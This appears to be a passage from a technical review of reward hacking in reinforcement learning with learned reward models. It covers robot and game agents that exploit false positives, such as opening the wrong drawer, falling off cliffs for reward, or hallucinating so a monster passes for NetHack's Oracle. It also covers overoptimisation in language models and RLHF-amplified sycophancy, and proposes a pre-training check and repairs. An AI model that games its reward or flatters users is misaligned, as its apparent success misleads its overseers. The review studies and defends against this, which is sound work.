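Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal and 0.25 and 0.20 to two competitors. With τ = 0.01, p is 0.99. If the similarity to the first competitor is instead 0.29, p drops to 0.73, and with a threshold of 0.9 the agent gets no reward. Because p depends only on the differences between the similarities, it stays the same if irrelevant content, such as a kitchen in the background, raises them all by the same amount.

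Baumli and colleagues trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where the agent finds, lifts and moves objects, and in AndroidEnv, where it opens apps on an emulated phone. The true reward rose along with the learned reward in both. A systematic gap separated the two, but "within the training budget" the researchers never saw the true reward fall while the learned reward kept rising. Part of the gap may come from the choice of goals, because the researchers plotted the learned reward for training goals and the true reward for held-out ones.

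Ending the episode at the first reward limits the damage from a false positive, because the agent can collect it only once per attempt. But the agent can still have an incentive to seek one. With γ = 0.99, a false positive after 10 steps is worth 0.90, while a real success after 50 steps is worth 0.61. The agents would have had reason to prefer an easy, repeatable false positive if they had found one.

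When the researchers increased CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it classified stored Playhouse images more accurately, and agents trained on its rewards earned more true reward. In AndroidEnv, wording the goal as a description of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than wording it as the instruction "Open [TASK]".

### Rising reward without a single success

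In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to place a nut on a peg. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B labelled each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, based on a few frames. These labels were the agent's only reward, though its learning algorithm also drew on a policy copied from demonstrations. Over five training runs, the predicted reward climbed but the agent never completed the task, so it was being rewarded for successes that hadn't happened. By contrast, the robots in the Robo-Dopamine test that stopped at good-enough states had earned their rewards for real progress.

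The result looks more dramatic than it would in normal use because Gumbsch and colleagues queried the model at every time step, which let the agent collect many false positives in one attempt. They did this to make the problem easier to see. In their main experiments, they queried the model once, at the end of the attempt.

Second, the model almost never rewarded success. On clips from three demonstrations, it rewarded 5.3 per cent of those where the task was unfinished and 0.6 per cent of those where it was complete. If the same rates held during training, an agent would have earned less reward per step with the nut in place than while the task was unfinished, so it would have had little incentive to keep the right solution once it found it. The experiment shows exploitation, but it can't show how much of the failure came from false positives and how much from missed successes.

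The main experiments separate these causes better. Gumbsch and colleagues left the model unchanged and rewrote only its instruction. In their method, Demo2Reward, a second vision-language model looks at the first one's mistakes on a few demonstrations and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the wording if it increases

(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly).

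Because the weight is small, the system will lose many true positives to remove a few false ones. The table shows the results of the rewriting on four tasks.

| Task | Successes recognised, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| PickPlace-Can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

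The last two tasks are the most informative, because agents reached higher true success rates on both even though the new instructions made the model miss more successes. The gap J between the true and false positive rates is misleading here because it doesn't account for how rare success is early in training. It fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on PickPlace-Can and from 0.32 to 0.07 on NutAssembly-Square, which would suggest that the new instructions were worse. If 2 attempts in 100 succeed, and the rates on demonstration clips carry over to the agent's own attempts, the model would reward both successes and about 26 failures with the original instruction for PickPlace-Can, but one or two successes and no failures with the new one.

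The original model often rewarded the robot for merely picking the object up. Any successful attempt includes this step, so an agent discovers it early.

On the four Meta-World tasks, rewriting the instruction raised success rates by up to 40 per cent. Even policies trained on the true reward peaked at only about 60 to 80 per cent success on these tasks. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the new instruction did as well as one trained on the true reward. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction. These comparisons isolate the effect of the instruction unusually well because the model and the learning algorithm stayed the same.

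### Montezuma's Revenge with artificial errors

A real reward model makes several kinds of error at once. To study them separately, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a program that read the player's position from the game. The agent had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and leave by a particular door, which required a key. For each instruction the agent carried out, such as climbing down a ladder, the program added a shaping reward to the task reward.

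One version of the program was perfect. A second also gave small rewards within a certain radius of each target. A third rewarded the right places but ignored the order of the instructions. Most agents also received a novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar observations.

| Signals added to the task reward | Success rate | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|---|
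| None | 0% | – |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus and perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty bonus and rewards near targets | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus and rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The area under the curve is larger when an agent earns more reward earlier in training. Agents with only a novelty bonus can be treated as agents whose instruction reward misses every success. They still did far better than agents that received the same bonus plus an instruction reward with false positives.

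When agents were rewarded for getting near targets, they fell off cliffs more often, because the spot where they fell could be close enough to a target to earn a reward. When instructions could be rewarded in any order, agents kept returning to collect the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Completing all the instructions would still have earned the most total reward, but the agents didn't learn to do this within the time budget, even with the novelty bonus.

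Even perfect instruction rewards alone led to slower learning than the novelty bonus alone, because agents with only the novelty bonus learned to jump straight to a rope, while agents following the instructions took a longer route by ladder and conveyor belt.

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues varied the amount of each error, either removing a percentage of the correct rewards or adding a one-off reward of 0.1 over the same percentage of the map. False positives again did more harm, but the comparison is uneven because ten per cent of a map contains many more places than ten per cent of a short list of targets. The agent would therefore have met false rewards more often than missing ones.

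### From artificial errors to a real reward model

Huang and colleagues found similar behaviour when the shaping reward was a real similarity score from a CLIP model fine-tuned on clips of expert play. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. The instructions were also used in order, each replaced by the next once the agent's rewards for it totalled 2.0, so an agent could reach the next instruction through false positives alone.

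The researchers then tested a correction called BiMI, which gives a single reward when the similarity passes a strict threshold. They set the threshold so that about 90 per cent of known successes would pass. The reward is

max(1[similarity ≥ threshold] − q, 0),

where the first term is 1 if the score passes and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of steps on which that instruction's score passed under the previous policy. If it passed on 30 per cent of steps, the next reward is only 0.7. A signal that responds to almost everything therefore loses most of its value.

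The table shows results for Pixl2R, which scores single frames. Precision is the share of positive judgements that were correct on held-out clips, using the same threshold. The scores combine success rates over many sub-tasks, and their scales differ between games.

| Game | Precision | No learned reward | Learned reward | Learned reward with BiMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
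| Minigrid | 0.70 | 24.9 | 12.4 | 37.5 |
| Crafter | 0.98 | 16.8 | 9.40 | 7.95 |

In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, only 2 per cent of positive judgements on the held-out clips were false, yet the agent's score fell by almost half. Errors on unfamiliar behaviour may explain part of the drop, but the instructions were also poor, because they were a fixed list that didn't account for events such as a zombie attack. The BiMI correction reduces rewards for frequent events, so it made performance worse in Crafter, where players need to repeat some actions, such as drinking water.

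Minigrid, a maze-like game with simple shapes, gives the clearest evidence that fewer false positives help. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI alone helped only slightly, but with a novelty bonus it raised the score to 0.267. Those agents trained for 8 million frames, and the researchers cite an estimate that mastering the game takes about a billion, so the results cover only early learning, not the agents' eventual performance.

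### Why a missed reward costs less than a false one

When a reward model misses a success, the agent receives less reward for the right behaviour but no extra reward for doing anything else, and the task reward or a novelty bonus can still guide it. A false positive rewards the agent for going to the wrong state, and each visit to that state adds more misleading experience.

Suppose an agent does the right thing in 1 per cent of its attempts, for a reward of 1, and a particular wrong thing in 20 per cent. Many algorithms strengthen a behaviour roughly in proportion to its frequency times how far its reward exceeds the average. If the reward model fails to reward half of the right attempts, the push towards the right behaviour falls by half, but nothing pushes the agent towards the wrong one.

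Now suppose the model always gives the right behaviour a reward of 1 but also gives the wrong behaviour a reward of 0.1. The average reward is 0.03, so the push is 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097 for the right behaviour and 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.014 for the wrong one. The wrong behaviour gets the stronger push at first, despite earning a tenth of the reward, because it is 20 times as common.

Huang and colleagues make a more general argument using heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan introduced in 2021. The agent receives an estimate h of the best return from each state as an extra reward, and it discounts later rewards more steeply to compensate. A number β between 0 and 1 controls both changes, and β = 1 gives the original task. The part of the agent's shortfall that comes from training on the altered task is at most

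(1 − β)γ · { E* Σ (βγ)^(t−1) [V*(s_t) − h(s_t)] + E_π Σ γ^(t−1) [h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)] }.

V* is the best possible return in the original task, and Ṽ* is the best possible return in the altered one. E* averages over attempts by the best policy, and E_π over attempts by the agent's own policy. The sums run over the steps t = 1, 2 and so on.

The first sum grows when h is too low, but only in states the best policy visits, while the second grows when h is too high in states the agent visits. Training sends the agent towards states where h is too high, so it can make the second sum larger. If h is consistently cautious, meaning that every state has an action whose reward plus discounted next estimate is at least h, the second sum can't be positive.

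This argument compares upper limits on the shortfall, so it doesn't prove that every false positive does more harm than every missed reward. Missed rewards do little harm only if the agent has something else to learn from. The original instruction for Stick-Pull produced no false positives on the demonstrations, but it also missed every success, so an agent with no other reward couldn't learn from it.

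### Wrong objects on a physical robot

A single misjudged location can trap an agent in a game, and a robot at a cluttered table can earn a false reward by performing the right action on the wrong object. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score attempts from 1 to 5. They used each to reward a robot arm controlled by π0, a pretrained policy. The learning algorithm adjusted the random input from which π0 generates actions and left π0 unchanged. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

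In the first task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. In the second, it had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. π0 started with a success rate of 20 per cent on both.

| Task | After training with RoboReward | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl on table | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in pot, then lid | 20% | 70% |

Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward frequently gave its top score when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. A top score ended the attempt, so the robot earned the reward without having tried the real task. In the two-stage task, false successes could also move the robot on to the lid while the corn was still outside the pot.

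Exploitation and real learning can happen in the same run. With RoboReward, the robot's success rate at moving the bowl more than doubled, even though some of its rewards reinforced mistakes. Robometer's training on mismatched instructions should help it detect a wrong object, but *CriticHack* showed that it can still be exploited.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more accurate rewards. Each model supplied the rewards and also decided when an attempt had succeeded, so a false positive changed both the reward and the experience that followed. The models also differed in form, since Robometer estimated continuous progress and RoboReward chose one of five scores. Each result came from only 20 trials. Chance could plausibly produce the difference on the bowl task (17 successes against 11), but the gap on the two-stage task (14 against 4) is harder to attribute to chance.

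### Two rewards that went wrong together

Adding a task reward doesn't always protect against exploitation. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues asked the language model Llama 2 to compare short messages that appear during the game NetHack, and fitted a reward model to its choices. They reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in an episode, which stopped the agent from collecting it repeatedly. After two billion training steps, agents trained with the learned reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score.

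In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. It earned the task reward when the Oracle's symbol was next to it. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to make themselves hallucinate, which causes the game to display monsters as other characters. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the agents earned the task reward without finding the real one.

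Neither reward alone led to this behaviour, an effect that Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues call "misalignment by composition". The agent probably learned to survive and explore from the learned reward, which let it discover a fault in the task reward. Agents trained only on the task reward rarely got far enough to find the fault, and a false Oracle brought no benefit under the learned reward alone.

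The error was in the hand-written check, so a more accurate learned reward might not have prevented the problem. Potential-based shaping might not have prevented it either, because it leaves any faults in the task reward in place.

### When a reward can be exploited in principle

These experiments raise the question of whether an imperfect learned reward can be safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) answer it for a strict definition of hackability. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other.

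Suppose that a robot can finish a task, wait, or move the wrong object. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the learned rewards are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Finishing has the highest reward under both, so they never rank two of these behaviours in opposite orders. But a policy can also choose between behaviours at random. If the robot finishes 50 per cent of the time and otherwise moves the wrong object, its average true reward is 0.50 and its average learned reward is 0.55. If it finishes 48 per cent of the time and otherwise waits, the averages are 0.48 and 0.59. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the learned reward and lowers the true one.

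Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, if the agent can choose among all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one rates all policies equally. Correctly implemented potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, so the shaped and unshaped rewards are an unhackable pair. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, an imperfect reward can be both useful and unhackable.

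Under this definition, a reward is hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never finds it. In the example, a perfect optimiser would still finish the task every time, because finishing has the highest learned reward. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Baumli and colleagues' result, but it does mean that an experiment without visible exploitation can't show that a reward is unhackable.

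### Why a small error on stored data is not enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a sufficiently accurate reward model leads to good policies. It relates the model's average error on its data to the regret, or lost return, of a policy that optimises the learned reward.

A small enough average error in the learned reward provably guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible action in every state, but the rarer the rarest cases are, the smaller the error has to be. Suppose one wrong behaviour makes up 1 in 10,000 examples and the reward model gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0. If every other score is correct, the average error is only 0.0001. But if that behaviour is easier than the real task, an agent may learn to do it every time, and the average error on the agent's own behaviour is then 1. To guarantee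 an error below 0.5 on this behaviour, the average error would have to be below 0.00005.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues show that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can stay within that error and still lead to a very bad policy. This can happen even when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy. Low error on stored data is therefore weak evidence that the policy will be good when the agent can produce behaviour that is rare in those data, such as the endless rallies in Pong.

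### The rise and fall measured in language models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against these, and measured the result with the large model. The large model served as the true reward, which they could compute as often as they liked.

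They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from their starting point. With d as the square root of this divergence, the change in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest learned reward, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

when they used reinforcement learning. Here α describes how much the true reward gains at first, and β how quickly the gains turn into losses. The two methods have different values of both.

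With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the first formula peaks at 1 when d = 2, returns to 0 at d = 4 and then becomes negative, while the learned reward can keep rising throughout. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, where the true reward is 1.36. The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this curve from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same measure, whereas an over-optimised one keeps improving on a measure that no longer matches the goal. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the reward model used for training no longer carried over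 to the other reward model.

Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable when a learned model supplies the reward for a language model. That claim applies if training goes far enough. The formulas don't show where the peak lies for a robot or a game. The studies above measured training in steps or attempts, but two agents can move very different distances from their starting policies in the same number of steps.

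### What separates the cases

Longer training gives an agent more chances to find an error, but it doesn't explain the different results, which depend on how easily the agent can reach the false reward. RoboReward mistakenly rewarded a robot for moving the wrong object, and this affected the robot within 10,000 steps because its pretrained policy already moved wrong objects. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge could earn a false reward by falling off a cliff from its first attempts. In both cases, the false reward was easier to reach than success. The agent in NetHack needed far more training to exploit the Oracle check, because it first had to survive long enough to find something that would make it hallucinate.

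How often the agent could collect a false reward probably mattered too. Baumli and colleagues' agents could earn one reward per attempt, while the Assemble-Nut agent could earn one at every step. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and learning algorithms, so we can't attribute their opposite outcomes to this difference alone. RoboReward shows that ending the attempt at the first success isn't enough if the model accepts the wrong object.

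Which results count as negative also depends on how exploitation is defined. Baumli and colleagues looked for a fall in true reward while the learned reward kept rising. By that test, Assemble-Nut wouldn't count as exploitation, because true success never rose. Nor would the bowl task with RoboReward, where true success rose from 20 to 55 per cent. Baumli and colleagues' result is good evidence that training didn't undo what the agents had learned, but it doesn't rule out that false positives slowed them down or taught them some wrong behaviour.

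## Testing the signal on the starting policy's own failures

A reward model with a low average error on stored data can still produce a bad policy, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed, so developers need another way to test it before training. *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, proposes running the starting policy, sorting its failures by type and comparing the scores the reward model gives each type. The idea came from the drawer experiments, in which a robot learned to open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

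### Two outcomes that rose together

In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it started. In most of the remaining failures, the arm achieves little. The researchers read the outcome from the simulator's internal state, which the reward model doesn't receive.

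The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 per cent of the time. Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In place of the task reward, the policy received Robometer's estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded, given once at the end of each attempt. In the control runs, the reward was true task completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened.

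| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer with dense progress | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The dense-progress variant follows the method Liang and colleagues published with Robometer. At each step, the robot gains the model's progress estimate and loses 1, and this penalty stops once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate crossed this threshold after 236 of 300 steps on average when the robot opened the wrong drawer, and after 295 when it succeeded. Opening the wrong drawer therefore led to about 59 fewer penalised steps than succeeding. *CriticHack* added up these rewards and gave the robot the total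 at the end of the attempt, so the variant doesn't show what happens when a robot receives them step by step.

Even the gain in success came partly from attempts that also pulled the upper drawer further out. Over eight Robometer runs, the share of attempts that opened only the middle drawer rose by 4.8 points, and the share that opened the middle drawer and also pulled out the upper one rose by 5.1. With true completion as the reward, those shares rose by 10.8 and 3.7 points.

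The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training with true completion. The 14.2-point difference between the two trained conditions has a wide 95 per cent interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than every completion policy. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with true completion.

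### How a good average hides a bad comparison

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

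On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 for successes against all failures, which looks good. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average of the comparisons with each type of failure:

A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong-object) + (1 − λ) · A(other),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. The AUROC against the other 352 failures was 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

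If every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the first term would be 0 and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76. Something similar happened with a second starting policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Across 20,992 attempts from before, during and after its further training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer higher than successes.

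A test of failure detection can have the same gap. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 30 successful and 70 failed attempts at seven tasks, and it detected failures better than the other models. But half of those failures were irreversible mistakes such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot made too little progress. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Robometer detects failures in which a robot skilfully does the right thing to the wrong object.

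*CriticHack* rescored stored videos with different instructions to find out why Robometer confused the drawers. With "pick up the cup", all the scores dropped almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. So Robometer's score depended on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. With the top-drawer instruction, RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer videos higher.

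Robometer's training did include videos paired with the wrong instructions, but it is easy to see that a video of a robot pouring water doesn't match an instruction to open a drawer. *CriticHack* recommends harder examples, in which the robot performs the instructed action on a different object in the same scene. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly for collecting robot failures. In its experiments, adding written descriptions of failures to a model's prompt helped little or not at all. Videos of real failures helped on simpler tasks, where the mistakes were visually obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object.

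### Which outcomes grow

The poor separation between successes and wrong-object failures explains why the accuracy check passed, but not why training made the wrong-object failures more common. After all, Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score. The explanation comes from a common training objective, which rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour:

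E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E[r] is the average reward of the trained policy π, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A rollout τ is one complete attempt. The policy that maximises this objective gives each rollout the probability

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt, because it keeps the starting policy's behaviour but shifts its probabilities towards higher rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole rollouts. With the formula for π_β, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest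 when π equals π_β.

To find out what happens to one type of outcome, we add up the probabilities of all its rollouts. Its new share is its old share times the average of exp(r/β) within the type, divided by the average of exp(r/β) over all rollouts. If β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The new share p_β of outcome c is then approximately

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts)/β].

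An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it doesn't score higher than success. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user.

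On the drawer task, Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Given the starting rates, the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. With 1/β = 0.5, the rule gives these changes:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score minus overall mean | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | +0.29 | 16.1% |
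| Other failure | 68.8% | −0.14 | 64.0% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase as attempts that had achieved little turn into one or the other. The researchers ran the second starting policy and the five policies trained from it with Robometer on the same 512 test scenarios. After training, 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures had become successes.

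Strong optimisation can make a failure more common even when weak optimisation makes it less common, because the highest scores then matter much more than the average. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with very high rewards can be enough to cause this. Suppose that 14 per cent of attempts are wrong-object failures, of which 95 per cent score 0.4 and 5 per cent score 1. Every other attempt scores 0.5. The wrong-object mean is 0.43, below 0.5, so weak optimisation makes these failures less common. Their share falls to about 13 per cent at 1/β = 1, but rises to about 56 per cent at 1/β = 10.

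*CriticHack* reached this second regime in a restricted setting, where the policy could only learn which of 24 fixed noise patterns to use when generating its movements. In two runs with Robometer and GRPO, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same kind of fall in true performance in language models, and the same formula covers both cases.

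### Adding the score to a true success reward

*CriticHack* doesn't test a learned reward that supplements a true task reward, as in shaping. The following first-order calculation is not from the preprint, but it uses the published means. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a true success, plus w times Robometer's score for the attempt. A wrong-object failure then earns 0.61w on average. The average over all attempts is 0.172 + 0.32w, because 17.2 per cent of them earn the success reward. Wrong-object failures grow only if

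0.61w > 0.172 + 0.32w,

which means that w has to exceed about 0.59. With w = 0.3, a wrong-object failure earns 0.18 and the average attempt earns 0.27, so training makes these failures less common. With w = 1, it earns 0.61 and the average attempt earns 0.49, so they grow, although the pressure towards success is much stronger.

The threshold is the success rate divided by the gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean, so it is low when success is rare. If the starting policy succeeded 1 per cent of the time, with the same mean scores for each type and the same number of wrong-object failures, the threshold would be about 0.03. A task reward therefore offers little protection at first on tasks where success is rare, which are the ones where shaping is most useful. As the robot succeeds more often, the average reward rises and the threshold rises with it, so failures that grew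 early in training may shrink later.

The weight w applies to the whole attempt. The drawer policy makes 75 decisions per attempt, so a constant score added at each decision with a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as w = 0.75. Potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 at every ending leaves the exponential tilt unchanged, because it adds the same total to every attempt from a given start.

### The check before training

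The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so a developer can apply it before training. *CriticHack* turns it into four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenarios.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object attempts have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

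On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the last step uses the mean of all attempts as the comparison.

| Drawer study | Wrong-object mean | Mean of all attempts | Wrong-object failures, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Robometer with dense progress | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
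| Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |

The check flagged all four, and in each case training with the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training with a true reward. The check used 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, while one training run used 5,040. On a physical robot, a person can label the outcomes from video. In the 120 real trials of the starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

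A few striking mistakes can't replace these averages. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found that Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, but only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. Such examples show that a reward model can score attempts too high or too low, but whether training amplifies a particular error depends on how the policy's other attempts score.

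### Choosing the right comparison

The fourth step is harder when a failure can replace only some of the other attempts. In the second task, a robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Half the demonstrations used the target and half used the decoy, and the starting policy chose mostly by position. When the researchers swapped a red cube with a decoy of nearly the same red, the robot's preference for each position hardly changed. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target, so the right comparison was between the scores of those two outcomes.

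Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. Training with Robometer raised their rate from 20 to 69 per cent, while training with the true reward eliminated them.

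With the two cubes swapped, the signal averaged 0.52 on decoy stacks and 0.73 on target stacks. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would not become more common, and their share fell from 18 per cent to 0. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts, which averaged 0.34, would have wrongly suggested that they would increase.

The third placement again put the target in the first position, but training attempts used a mix of near-red and blue decoys. Robometer separated blue from red more reliably than near-red from red. Because the policy chose a position in the same way for both decoys, the scores pooled across them favoured the target. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18 per cent to 0.

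The researchers made all three predictions before the training runs, so this is the strongest evidence for the rule. The check can also depend heavily on knowing how the starting policy chooses. The researchers first had to find out that it chose by position, and a developer who missed this could have compared the wrong groups.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check flags a reward model, the researchers recommend changing the reward, because gentler optimisation only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. Their repair removes the credit a robot gets for moving objects the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the state at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It returns the unnamed objects to their starting positions, renders the images again and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer,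 the new images show the drawer in its starting position and the gripper in the air.

On the drawer task, this lowered the wrong-object mean from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. On the physical robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the most harm, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

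Rendering the final scene again without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, and training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Subtracting Robometer's score for the wrong-drawer instruction worsened the ranking of successes and wrong-object failures.

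Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can move individual objects and someone to specify which objects are relevant to the instruction. A simulator with that much information can often measure success directly, as it did in both of these tasks. The repair is more useful where success is hard to define but the relevant objects are known. It would be less suitable where the robot has to move an obstacle that the instruction doesn't mention, because the reset would put the obstacle back.

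Another option is to train a separate classifier on labelled outcomes. For the drawer task, the researchers trained one on 384 labelled attempts, including some by policies already trained on learned rewards. The classifier gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. Using the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's did no better.

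### What the check can miss

The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies in which the researchers updated the full movement generator, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. But the studies cover only two simulated tasks and three starting policies. They support the rule for failures in which the robot acts on the wrong object, but don't show how well it works for other kinds of exploitation.

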